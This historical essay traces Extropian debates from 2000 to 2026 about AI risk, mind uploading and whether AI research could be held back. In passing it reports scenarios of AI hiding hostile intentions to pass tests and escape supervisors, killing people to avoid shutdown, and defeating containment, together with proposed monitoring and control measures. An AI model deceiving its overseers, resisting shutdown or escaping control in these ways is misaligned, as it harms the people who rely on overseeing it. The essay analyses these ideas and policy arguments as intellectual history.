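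He also thought that nobody could keep a useful AI confined. People would want an AI because it could find solutions they could not foresee (otherwise a simple program would do), so they also could not foresee how it might escape. Its owners would have little incentive to confine it carefully, since an AI that could play the markets or run a factory would be worth a fortune.

Later that month Molloy repeated that friendliness would spread because friendly AIs would terminate unfriendly ones. Leitl answered that even if breeding made the average AI friendlier, the outcome would depend only on the first AI to enter a loop of self-improvement, because it would wipe out its competitors and then fill the world with its own varied descendants.

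Suppose breeders produce a billion AIs, of which 1% are hostile, and their tests catch 99.9% of the hostile ones. About 10,000 hostile AIs pass. They are only one in 100,000 of those that remain, so Molloy's method would work very well if the first AI to improve itself were a random survivor. But it is unlikely to be random, because a hostile AI that has hidden its intentions has more reason than the others to escape its supervisors and increase its power. And if breeders keep the AIs that look friendly, they may be selecting for the ability to pass the test.

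Developers now use a milder form of Molloy's idea when they train AI systems by rewarding behaviour that people approve of. This makes the systems much more helpful and polite, but the problem Leitl raised remains, because good behaviour in the situations developers have tested doesn't guarantee good behaviour in all others.

Leitl had a further reason to doubt that an advanced AI would be friendly to people. In game theory, cooperation tends to emerge when the same players meet repeatedly, recognize one another and all benefit. He thought AIs might satisfy these conditions among themselves, but that a superintelligence would gain nothing measurable from humans and would treat them as either a threat or irrelevant. He expected the most advanced AIs to exceed people in complexity by more than people exceed viruses.

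### Could people improve themselves gradually?

Samantha Atkins wanted to avoid the contest by starting with people. On 27 September 2000 she suggested that volunteers gradually add hardware and software to themselves, first outside the body and later inside it. Humans would stay involved throughout, and the result would probably still care about humanity.

Leitl replied that augmenting people would be slow, technically demanding and dangerous, since it involved brain surgery. It would also require a thorough understanding of the biological system in order to join it to a very different one. He thought augmentation could work in principle if no evolved AI appeared in the meantime. But he expected that within 20 to 30 years molecular circuits would provide enough computing power to breed an AI from scratch, and that augmentation would have made hardly any progress by then. The AI would then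 leave augmented people as far behind as everyone else.

Atkins answered that people were already augmenting themselves with devices, though they still carried them in bags and pockets. Many forecasters expected office workers to be online almost continuously by 2009. She said she would be very surprised if implantable memory modules were not available within Leitl's timeframe of 20 to 30 years. She also doubted that unaugmented humans were clever or cooperative enough to build a full AI. If they were not, augmentation would have to come first.

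Leitl also objected that a cyborg's biological parts would slow her down. Atkins replied that an augmented person could direct several software agents, each running at full speed, and judge their work herself. This is a good answer as long as the agents are less intelligent than she is. If they become much more intelligent, she can no longer judge their work, and waiting for her approval holds them back.

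So far the evidence favours Leitl on implants. Nobody sells a memory module for healthy brains, and AI has advanced far more than brain surgery has. Atkins was right about continuous connection, and unaugmented people were able to build very capable AI with the help of ordinary computers. Leitl's molecular circuits have not arrived either. In October 2000 he said he would be very surprised not to see primitive ones within 20 years, but manufacturers kept shrinking silicon transistors instead.

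They also disagreed about what to plan for. Leitl said Atkins's proposal assumed a slow Singularity that almost everybody could keep up with, which he thought unlikely. She thought it best to plan for a slow one, because people might then be able to influence its course for a little longer. That makes sense if nobody can do anything about a fast Singularity, but Leitl thought people could delay the AI that would cause it.

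Atkins questioned whether an AI would kill people. Leitl had suggested that a rogue AI might do so to stop them from switching it off. She pointed out that a sufficiently advanced AI would be impossible to kill, so it would have no need to. Her argument does not cover the period before the AI became that powerful, or Leitl's other fear, that an AI would have a use for the atoms in human bodies. On 2 October Atkins wrote that if he was right about that, everyone should work to make sure nobody ever built such a thing. She refused to believe that survival of the fittest was the best a superintelligence could come up with. But her conditional conclusion was close to Leitl's, except that he wanted to stop AI only until there were mature uploads.

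### The people who went first and the people who refused

Den Otter planned to be among the first uploads, but Leitl thought it unlikely that anyone on the list would be. In the message that defined the two kinds of upload, Leitl acknowledged that everyone else would depend on the "milk of posthuman kindness". The mature uploads would have to protect ordinary people from AIs and not kill those people themselves.

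His own argument about cooperation makes this hard to count on. A mature upload would gain no more from dealing with humans than a superintelligent AI would, so only her remaining human feelings could make her help. Leitl acknowledged this in a passage that Molloy quoted, writing that an outsider would see little difference between a group of competing uploads and a group of AIs. He hoped that one or two of the uploads might still be human and nice enough to pull bystanders into the virtual world before becoming superintelligent. One such upload might be enough if the others did not stop her.

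In May 2001 he also warned that the most advanced uploads might tire of waiting for the rest, "in which case we're dead meat, too". At the speeds he expected, the wait could seem very long to them. If slower people took ten years to decide, a mature upload running a thousand times faster would wait 10,000 years of her own time. She would also have to give up matter and energy that she could use herself.

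Leitl compared the change to a train that would tear up the platform as it left, so that people who stayed behind would probably die. In September 2000 the example was the Amish, who limit their use of modern technology. Molloy asked what was wrong with letting them go extinct. Leitl answered that in principle nothing was, but that being human he would object. He would offer them a choice and upload those who refused by force. He would then erase their memory of what had just happened and give them the illusion that life was continuing as before. They could go on in this way, with opportunities to leave, for as long as he could spare the resources. (One archive copy loses the end of that last condition, but Molloy's reply preserves it.)

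Molloy asked whether Leitl would also upload mass murderers. The question is reasonable for any plan to rescue everybody, because someone would have to decide how much power each rescued person should have.

By the following May, Leitl was less sure what to do. He asked whether people who refused uploading were making an informed choice and whether others had to respect it. One possibility was to upload them anyway, tell them so, give them a day or two to see whether they liked it, and then let them end their lives if they wished. This was more honest than the earlier plan, but it still offered no return to a biological body.

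Leitl called all this ethically "iffy", and it is hard to reconcile with his statement to Yudkowsky in June 2002 that absolute control and enforcement were intrinsically evil. People who lived in a simulation without knowing it would be under the absolute control of whoever ran the computer. Leitl could have answered that these people would otherwise die, whereas a Sysop would control people who were in no such danger. But Yudkowsky also thought that humanity would probably destroy itself if nobody built a benevolent AI, so both men accepted a great deal of control over people as a way to save them.

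### From worm to human

On 29 September 2000, Leitl proposed a way to bring mature uploads closer, starting with nematodes. He thought that if someone immediately set up and funded a large project, researchers should be able to make "individually realistic" computer models of these worms in 10 to 15 years. They would then progress from the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans* to the fruit fly, an intermediate species he did not name, the mouse and finally the human. He gave no dates for the later steps. He hoped that a simulated worm would persuade people to develop ways of vitrifying the brains of the dying (cooling them to a glass-like state without ice crystals) so that they could be uploaded later.

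*C. elegans* was the obvious place to begin because it has only 302 neurons, and biologists have known how they connect since 1986. But *We Haven't Uploaded Worms* explains that a modeller also needs to know how strongly each connection acts and how much input makes each neuron fire, and nobody had found a way to measure these values in real worms. In 2005 Suzuki and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to find values that produced roughly wormlike behaviour. When they simulated a poke on the head, the model backed away, as a real worm would. *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes* calls the invented values "kind of cheating".

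Three days before he made his forecast, Leitl had written that the only two realistic ways to get the data for a mind were to evolve it or to scan an animal. Suzuki and colleagues needed both, since they took the wiring from real worms and evolved the rest. Their model could behave like worms in general, but it could not preserve anything a particular worm had learned. That difference is crucial for an upload, because a model with a human's wiring and invented connection strengths would be a different person.

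Measurements of real worms have since shown that the wiring leaves out even more. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues published an atlas of how neurons in living worms respond when others are activated one at a time. The responses often differed from what the wiring predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance. In 2024 Mengdi Zhao and colleagues published a more detailed model, in which 136 of the worm's neurons steer a simulated body towards food, but they too had to fit the connection strengths instead of measuring them all in one animal.

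Leitl's forecast for the worm was therefore wrong, although his condition was not met. OpenWorm, the best-known attempt to simulate the worm, began in 2011 and relied largely on volunteers. More money would probably have helped, but the methods Randi and colleagues used to switch on single neurons with light did not exist in 2000.

Researchers have made much faster progress in mapping brains than in emulating them. In 2024 Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. The same year, Philip Shiu and colleagues used an earlier version of the map to build a simulation. It correctly predicted many of the neurons that take part in feeding and grooming, even though it gave every neuron the same basic electrical properties, which is strong evidence that wiring alone can reveal a lot. But the simulation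 leaves out most of the chemical signalling that alters a fly's behaviour from moment to moment, and it does not contain a particular fly's memories.

In 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of about one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, containing about 200,000 cells and more than 500 million connections. The team had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the same tissue while the mouse was alive, so modellers can test their simulations against real activity. A whole mouse brain is several hundred times larger than the mapped volume. In 2024, Alexander Shapson-Coe and colleagues published a map of a similar volume of human brain tissue, which surgeons had removed from a patient. A whole human brain is about a million times larger.

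By 2026 the maps had reached the mouse, the third animal Leitl named, but nobody had published an emulation of an individual worm, the first animal on his list. Each step up is also much larger than the last. The fly has about 460 times as many neurons as the worm, the mouse about 500 times as many as the fly, and a human more than 1,000 times as many as the mouse. Even after emulating a human, researchers would have only an immature upload, which by Leitl's own account could not protect anyone.

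Leitl's date for AI was much more accurate than his date for worms. He had expected enough computing power to breed an AI between 2020 and 2030. Highly capable AI did arrive in the 2020s, though by a different method and on different hardware.

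## Could AI research have been held back until uploads were ready?

Leitl's mature uploads could protect people only if nobody built a self-improving AI first. He posted a plan for ensuring this in March 2002, and from 8 to 13 June he defended the general idea on the Extropians list. Yudkowsky told Leitl he was trying to wish a risk out of existence. By 2023 Yudkowsky wanted governments to stop anyone from developing more powerful AI, and he hoped people would use the time to make themselves more intelligent.

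### The plan of March 2002

On 7 March Leitl wrote that he thought AI was inevitable in the long run and did not oppose it as such. He objected to anyone building a self-improving seed AI while most people still thought at biological speed and depended on the Earth's ecology to survive. He offered to list some countermeasures and, after another subscriber asked to see them, posted them on 10 March.

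Some of the measures would hold AI back. Anyone who bred AI by artificial evolution would have to use computers not connected to a network, follow written containment rules, and wipe the machines before using them for anything else. Authorities would track AI researchers and sales of computer clusters. Nobody would make an AI smarter than a chimpanzee or a dog until people were ready. Engineers would also make the internet harder to take over, partly by releasing a worm (a program that copies itself between computers) to find the internet's weak points.

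Leitl's other proposals were meant to bring uploads nearer. He suggested funding the freezing, slicing and scanning of brains, as well as self-copying machines that could establish a base in space. The first few uploads would act as regulators while as many people as possible uploaded, and then the restrictions would end. Leitl admitted that he disliked half of his list.

Atkins (2002) answered that freedom was more important than tracking everyone who might be a little scary. She asked what would keep the worm from becoming intelligent and what being ready would look like. Leitl replied that the worm would be unable to think, and that being ready would mean having between a few million and a billion uploads, preferably off the planet. He wanted to reduce the number of places where a runaway AI could start and the spare computing power it could seize, but was not trying to achieve absolute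 security.

Clemmensen thought the plan might prevent some catastrophes, but its most important parts would take too long. He argued that Microsoft would not make its software secure until somebody forced it to, which would take years. He also thought there were too many computer scientists to monitor, and that a bureaucracy large enough to try would be easy to corrupt or evade. Someone might also turn the protective worm into a hostile one that the network already accepted.

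### The demand for a scenario

The June dispute grew out of Leitl's charge that a very small group would impose its own idea of consensus through an AI. Lee Corbin answered that some small group would build a superhuman AI sooner or later. He feared that a group that saved time by leaving out friendliness would succeed first, so he wanted to encourage researchers who tried to include it. Leitl replied on 8 June that people should reduce the rate of the most dangerous experiments and push for technologies that made humans less vulnerable. He did not want to stop all AI research, since AI at the level of an insect or a small mammal seemed fairly safe. He also thought a secret project was unlikely to reach the dangerous level while still secret.

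Yudkowsky said he had heard that Leitl expected this to end with five uploads, who refused to enhance their own intelligence, forcibly uploading millions or billions of people and scattering them over the solar system before the Singularity began. Yudkowsky thought this far too hard to be feasible. Leitl answered that he had made the scenario up on the spot and thought it too idiotic for general discussion, and he asked Yudkowsky to take out the words "forcibly upload". Yudkowsky, who said the scenario came from a private online chat, described it more fully the next day. In his account, the small group would scan a few million people, suspend them, distribute them around the solar system, and only then allow anyone to become more intelligent.

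Leitl disowned less than he appeared to, because the plan he had posted in March also included a small first group of uploads, a mass uploading and an end to the restrictions. He didn't mention force in that plan, but in 2000 he had written that he would forcibly upload people who refused.

On 8 June Yudkowsky asked Leitl, "WHAT IS YOUR SCENARIO?" He wanted to know how long the vulnerability window would last, what would close it, and how uploading could come before seed AI when uploading needed so much computing power and neuroscience. Leitl said he had no specific scenario, but he expected the window to close gradually as people moved to faster hardware and could face a runaway AI "in person, and as meaningful players". He thought uploading would come first because people would advance it while preventing anyone from building a seed AI. He said enforcing a ban was a separate issue that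 people would deal with in due time.

Leitl did offer a general model, in which self-improving AIs start at a few points in a slowly changing world and then grow exponentially. People could influence the number of starting points and the rate of growth. Yudkowsky complained that Leitl had not connected either variable to anything in the real world. This was unfair about the number of starting points, which depends on how many projects have enough hardware, and the March plan had proposed to track them. But Leitl had little to say about the rate of growth. Of his measures, only cutting off parts of the network would slow an AI that had already begun to improve itself.

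Yudkowsky was right that people had to discuss how a ban on AI research would be enforced before deciding whether to support it. The value of a ban depends on who obeys it, so nobody can judge one without some idea of how it would work.

### Would a ban stop the careful researchers first?

Yudkowsky argued that an attempt to slow research would affect universities and non-profit groups before companies, companies before the military, and liberal democracies before rogue states. The people most likely to be careful would therefore stop first.

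Suppose, using invented figures, that there are ten careful projects and two careless ones, all equally likely to succeed, and that together they have a 12% chance each year of producing a seed AI. A careful project's AI turns out well half the time, and a careless project's never does. Without a ban, the first seed AI has about a 42% chance of turning out well. Now suppose a ban stops eight of the careful projects but neither of the careless ones. The yearly chance of a seed AI falls to 4%, but if one appears, its chance of turning out well is only 25%.

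Whether this ban is a good idea depends on how long uploads take. If they take 15 years, the ban raises the chance of developing them before a seed AI is built from about 15% to 54%, and it is worthwhile if the uploads have more than about a 61% chance of turning out well. If they take 40 years, the ban does more harm than good even if the uploads are certain to turn out well.

A restriction that stopped the same proportion of careful and careless projects would not have this drawback. In the example, it would be worth having whenever uploads had more than a 42% chance of turning out well, however long they took, as long as waiting brought no other dangers. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strong against an appeal to researchers' consciences but weaker against a control on hardware, because careless projects need hardware as much as careful ones do. But a national control would not apply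 in other countries, and governments might exempt their own armies.

His other argument was that Leitl's plan required enough computing power to run millions of uploads, but also required that nobody build an AI on a machine in the basement. Yudkowsky asked sarcastically whether a world government would own all the computers, and said that even this would not work. If one brain needs 10<sup>15</sup> instructions per second, as Hanson assumed, a million uploads would need 10<sup>21</sup>. If regulators missed a thousandth of that capacity, somebody would have the computing power of a thousand brains. Leitl himself believed that a bred AI would use its hardware far more efficiently than an emulated brain could.

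Regulators could, however, have put the uploads in a few guarded facilities, or in space, as Leitl preferred, and restricted sales of similar computers to everyone else. This would have been possible only if the new chips had gone mainly to the uploads, but manufacturers pay for better chips by selling them to as many customers as they can.

### How many policemen and soldiers?

On 9 June Michael Roy Ames (2002), who was working on AI himself, called Leitl's proposal "totally impractical". He thought it literally impossible to restrict dangerous experiments, because anyone could run them on millions of computers around the world. He agreed that people should become less vulnerable, but thought they should do so by becoming more powerful, which now required more intelligence in tools and in organizations. He argued that if the good guys refused to use AI, the bad guys would use it anyway.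 He wanted an effective defence against them, so he considered relinquishing AI the same as suicide.

Ames's argument about defence works only if the good guys can control what they build. He said that how an AI turned out depended on how people built it, but Leitl doubted that anyone knew how to build a safe one.

Smigrodzki (2002), in *Fluffy bunnies and the FAI*, found Leitl's idea "much more congenial" but feared that Yudkowsky was right. He thought it might be extremely difficult or impossible to slow AI research while developing a practical method of uploading, so an unfriendly AI would probably appear long before uploads could protect anyone. He thought the best solution was to build a Friendly AI deliberately. He then asked Leitl what laws and how many policemen and soldiers halting AI research would take.

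Leitl replied on 13 June that he had no time for a proper analysis, but named several measures. Smigrodzki answered most of them the same day. Atkins had already commented on containment in March.

| Leitl's measure | What it was for | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Make vendors liable for insecure systems, and break up existing monopolies | A runaway AI would find fewer computers to take over | Breaking up monopolies might produce the "creative chaos" that leads to inventions (Smigrodzki) |
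| Analyse network traffic as it happens, and build in ways to partition the network or shut parts of it down | Operators could contain an AI that had begun to spread | Most AI researchers planned to work on local machines, so this would slow only the AI's spread, when it was already too late (Smigrodzki) |
| Track hardware purchases, published research and competent AI researchers | Authorities could find a project before it succeeded | Governments could do this, but would not be frightened enough to do it in time (Smigrodzki) |
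| Conduct dangerous research under strict containment rules | An experiment could not escape | Containment was "really insufficient" (Atkins) |

Leitl said that none of this guaranteed anything, but that it would reduce the risk with tolerable side effects.

Smigrodzki thought holding back AI would require much more drastic measures. He expected that by 2020 a desktop computer would match the hardware of a human brain, and people could download programs for many low-level and intermediate mental tasks. Even a group of religious fanatics might then be able to "cobble together a god". To prevent this, he thought, governments would have to watch every computer and programmer in the world, which would require political unification with China and Russia or a nuclear war against them. Without unification, competing military laboratories would build superhuman AI before any terrorists did.

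Leitl called the claim about fanatics remarkably silly. He still expected any successful AI to be bred, and thought this would take a ridiculous amount of hardware. He argued that a facility that large would be impossible to miss, as would the sudden disappearance of several leading researchers. Governments already regulated genetic engineering with dangerous pathogens, work that also required trained experts, large facilities and special supplies. He did not expect human-level AI for decades, and guessed that three-dimensional molecular circuits would take until at least 2040, though he called the date meaningless.

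Smigrodzki replied that an autocratic state could hide even a nuclear weapons project. He also thought Leitl contradicted himself by condemning work on Friendly AI as dangerous while dismissing the people doing it as too incompetent to get started. Leitl conceded that no current attempt was a threat, and added that if he thought one had a chance, he would use explosives instead of words. But he thought the ideas were dangerous because they might inspire people who were more likely to succeed.

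This is a reasonable answer, since laws take a long time to pass and are easier to write before an industry depends on what they restrict. But it made Leitl's political task harder, because he needed governments to impose expensive controls against a danger that, by his own account, did not yet exist.

The last objection of the week came from Colin Hales, the subscriber who had asked for Leitl's list in March. He expected a ban on AI to fail, as the American ban on alcohol had in the 1920s, and feared it would drive the work underground. He mentioned that his fifteen-year-old son, who had never built anything before, had just put together several powerful computers in a day of work experience. Instead of a ban, he preferred education, openness and watchfulness.

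### Could the measures have worked?

The measures of 13 June meet only part of Yudkowsky's demand, because they describe how to restrain AI but not how uploads would arrive or when the restraint would end. The March plan fills these gaps with research on scanning, a first group of regulators and a target of at least a few million uploads. Together the two lists form a scenario that people could examine, so Leitl had more of an answer than he claimed. He still lacked a timetable, a budget, and any account of which governments would enforce the rules on the others.

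Later events support him on one important point. Ames was wrong that nobody could restrict this kind of research, at least in its most expensive form, because the most capable AI systems of the 2020s need data centres that cost billions, use enormous amounts of electricity and are easy to find. No group of fanatics has built a superintelligence on desktop computers.

But the measures would probably have missed the research that led to those systems. The neural network that won the image-recognition contest of 2012 was trained on two gaming graphics cards. A regulator tracking large clusters and looking for artificial evolution would have had no reason to notice it. By the time AI needed huge facilities, the methods were public and many companies knew how to use them. A ban could still have stopped the largest systems, but it would have had to cover an established industry.

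A ban would also have had to last a long time. If it had begun in June 2002, it would have lasted more than 24 years by October 2026, when nobody had yet emulated an individual worm. More money would have sped up the research, as Leitl intended, but he was waiting for millions of re-encoded human minds. But the nanotechnological war that Yudkowsky had feared did not happen in that time.

### Who had to prove what?

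Leitl argued on 9 June that the burden of proof lay with Yudkowsky, because Yudkowsky wanted to do something extremely dangerous that would change all the rules. Yudkowsky declined to play "burden-of-proof tennis", saying he could just as easily reply that Leitl was proposing a regulation where none existed.

Leitl had the better principle. The burden of showing that a risk to other people's lives is acceptable should fall on whoever wants to take it, not on the people at risk. Restricting a computer scientist's work is a real harm, but a much smaller one than killing everybody. By May 2004 the Singularity Institute had adopted much the same rule for its own projects.

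Yudkowsky did not meet that standard in 2002. He wrote that failure was by no means "the default" for someone smart enough to build a seed AI. But someone who can make a mind powerful may not be able to make it benevolent, and he had no working system to support his claim. He also said that only two outcomes were possible, a successful Singularity or extinction, and that Friendly AI was the closest means of reaching the first. This last claim assumed that Friendly AI was feasible. On the same day, Finney had doubted that AI was making much progress of any kind.

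Even under this principle, Leitl had to defend his own plan. He could have been right that nobody should build a seed AI but wrong that a ban would reduce the danger. A ban that stopped only careful researchers could increase the danger, and he was asking other people to bear that risk too. He needed to give some reason to think the ban would hold. He gave none on 9 June but offered a few four days later, the best of which was that large facilities are hard to hide. Each man criticized the other's plan more convincingly than he defended his own, and neither had shown that his own was likely to succeed.

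### Yudkowsky's later support for a halt

Yudkowsky continued for some years to doubt that restrictions would work. In a 2008 book chapter on AI and global risk, he dismissed any strategy that needed everyone to cooperate as unworkable, though he allowed that a strategy needing only a majority could sometimes work if there were decades to spare.

In March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs. Governments would shut down the large clusters of graphics chips, track every such chip sold, and limit the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, lowering the limit as training methods became more efficient. The moratorium would also apply to governments and militaries. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, he wrote, the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike.

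He called for further restrictions in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They proposed that nobody should own more than eight of the most advanced graphics chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and that it should be illegal to publish research on more powerful or efficient AI methods.

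Much of this resembles what Leitl wanted in 2002, including the tracking of hardware and the attention to published research. The main difference is enforcement. Leitl compared his rules to those for genetic engineering and did not explain how every country would come to adopt them. Yudkowsky's rules would apply to every country and rest on the threat of force, which is closer to what Smigrodzki had said a ban would require. Yudkowsky had once objected to Leitl that restrictions would stop careful researchers first. A treaty that covered armies and hostile states would avoid that problem, but its success would depend on whether the great powers signed it and kept to it. No such treaty exists as of October 2026.

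Yudkowsky also changed his mind about what should happen during the delay. In 2023 he said that a sane planet would shut AI down and work on making people more intelligent. He thought the chance of success was small. One possibility he mentioned was to slice and scan a brain, simulate it, and then upgrade the upload or run it faster. He called this quite dangerous too, but less lethal than AI.

### The reunion of January 2026

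On 9 January 2026, Yudkowsky met Max More, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More online for an unmoderated discussion, the first in a series organized by the Human+ AI Project. Vita-More, a designer and futurist, had also been prominent among the Extropians. In *AI and Human Change*, Vita-More (2025) invited people to hear four old friends with different views and said that Yudkowsky wanted a global halt.

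Yudkowsky repeated his case for a treaty. According to an unsigned summary, Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), Vita-More asked what he would do about people who built AI despite an agreement. He imagined that the United States and China had agreed that nobody should build AI, but North Korea had gone ahead. The two powers would then bomb North Korea's data centres with conventional weapons, because they feared AI more than nuclear weapons. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), a review by a self-described member of the pro-AI camp, adds that Yudkowsky would call the bombing a success if humanity survived, even if it started a conventional war.

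More objected that preventing AI would require so much control from above that the control itself would threaten human freedom, much as Atkins had argued in March 2002. More also said that people would die of ageing during a delay, when advanced AI might prevent it. About 60 million people die each year, so if an AI built at once would have saved all of them, a 20-year delay would lead to about 1.2 billion deaths, equal to 15% of the world's population. Even counting only people now alive, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 15 percentage points. More and Yudkowsky could agree on this arithmetic and still disagree about the treaty, because their estimates of the danger are very different.

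Sandberg agreed that treaties can be powerful, but he pointed out that AI needs less hardware as it becomes more efficient, whereas making nuclear weapons requires huge enrichment plants. This is a serious problem for any long halt. If the computing power needed for a dangerous AI halves every year (an invented rate), a project that needs 100,000 chips today will need about 100 in ten years. Yudkowsky had proposed a limit that falls over time and a ban on publishing better methods to deal with this, but 100 chips are much easier to hide than 100,000. The computer scientist Mark Miller has a different objection. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's description of a long conversation between him and Yudkowsky, Miller argues that a pause would make it more likely that a single superintelligence ends up in control, the outcome he fears most. Leitl had feared the same outcome, but he thought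 a pause would protect against it.

Sandberg also suggested reaching superintelligence through brain emulation, which would become more feasible as AI drove down the cost of data centres. According to the Stellar Moments summary, Yudkowsky was fairly receptive. He said a hundred "extremely paranoid" uploads could modify one of their number, watch what changed, and carefully work their way up to superintelligence, or at least far enough to work out how to make AI safe. He had "some hope" for raising human intelligence, because many people start out friendly and others can tell whether they have really become smarter. But he thought an AI's good behaviour today does not show whether it will still be on people's side when it is much more intelligent than they are.

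Mindplex, by contrast, says that Yudkowsky "remains skeptical" of the idea that people might augment their own brains by merging with AI or using it to improve their thinking. The two accounts are compatible if he was doubtful about merging with AI but hopeful about raising human intelligence without it, which is also what he had said in 2023.

The proposal for a hundred uploads reverses much of what he told den Otter in 1999. He said then that uploading needed a superhuman observer and that an upgraded human was far more likely to go insane than a cleanly designed AI. Under the new proposal, ordinary uploads would do the observing. He still thinks such upgrades are dangerous, which is presumably why the uploads have to be paranoid and change only one member at a time. But he now thinks people have a better chance of managing that danger than of making an AI safe.

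Yudkowsky's opinion of AI changed because of how developers came to build it. He told the others that any "black box" method, one whose workings the designers cannot understand, would end badly if it produced a superintelligence. Friendly AI was supposed to have a clean design that people could inspect, the standard he had set in March 1999 when he said he would trust no mind without seeing its source code. Leitl similarly objected to breeding an AI because nobody would understand the result. Yudkowsky has gone further since 2002, saying in January that he had become much more pessimistic even about transparent designs after watching how people handled opaque ones.

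He still believes that minds smarter than today's humans will have to solve the problem. In June 2002 he wrote that anything that called in "the transhuman cavalry" would count as a win, and he named Friendly AI as the nearest source of it. He now expects enhanced humans to be a safer source. In 2002 he also asked Leitl for an "exit strategy", a way for a delay to end, and enhancement is his own answer. Like Leitl's answer, it has the weakness that nobody knows how long the delay would have to last.

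The treaty might also delay uploads. A hundred uploads would need large computers and a lot of brain research, and Sandberg expected the AI industry to make both cheaper. A limit on advanced chips would remove some of that help unless the governments made an exception for brain emulation. In 2023 Yudkowsky had considered an exception for AI trained only on biology, which could speed up work on the brain. But an exception for running uploads would let somebody own the kind of computer that the treaty was meant to forbid, and inspectors would have to make sure that it ran only uploads.
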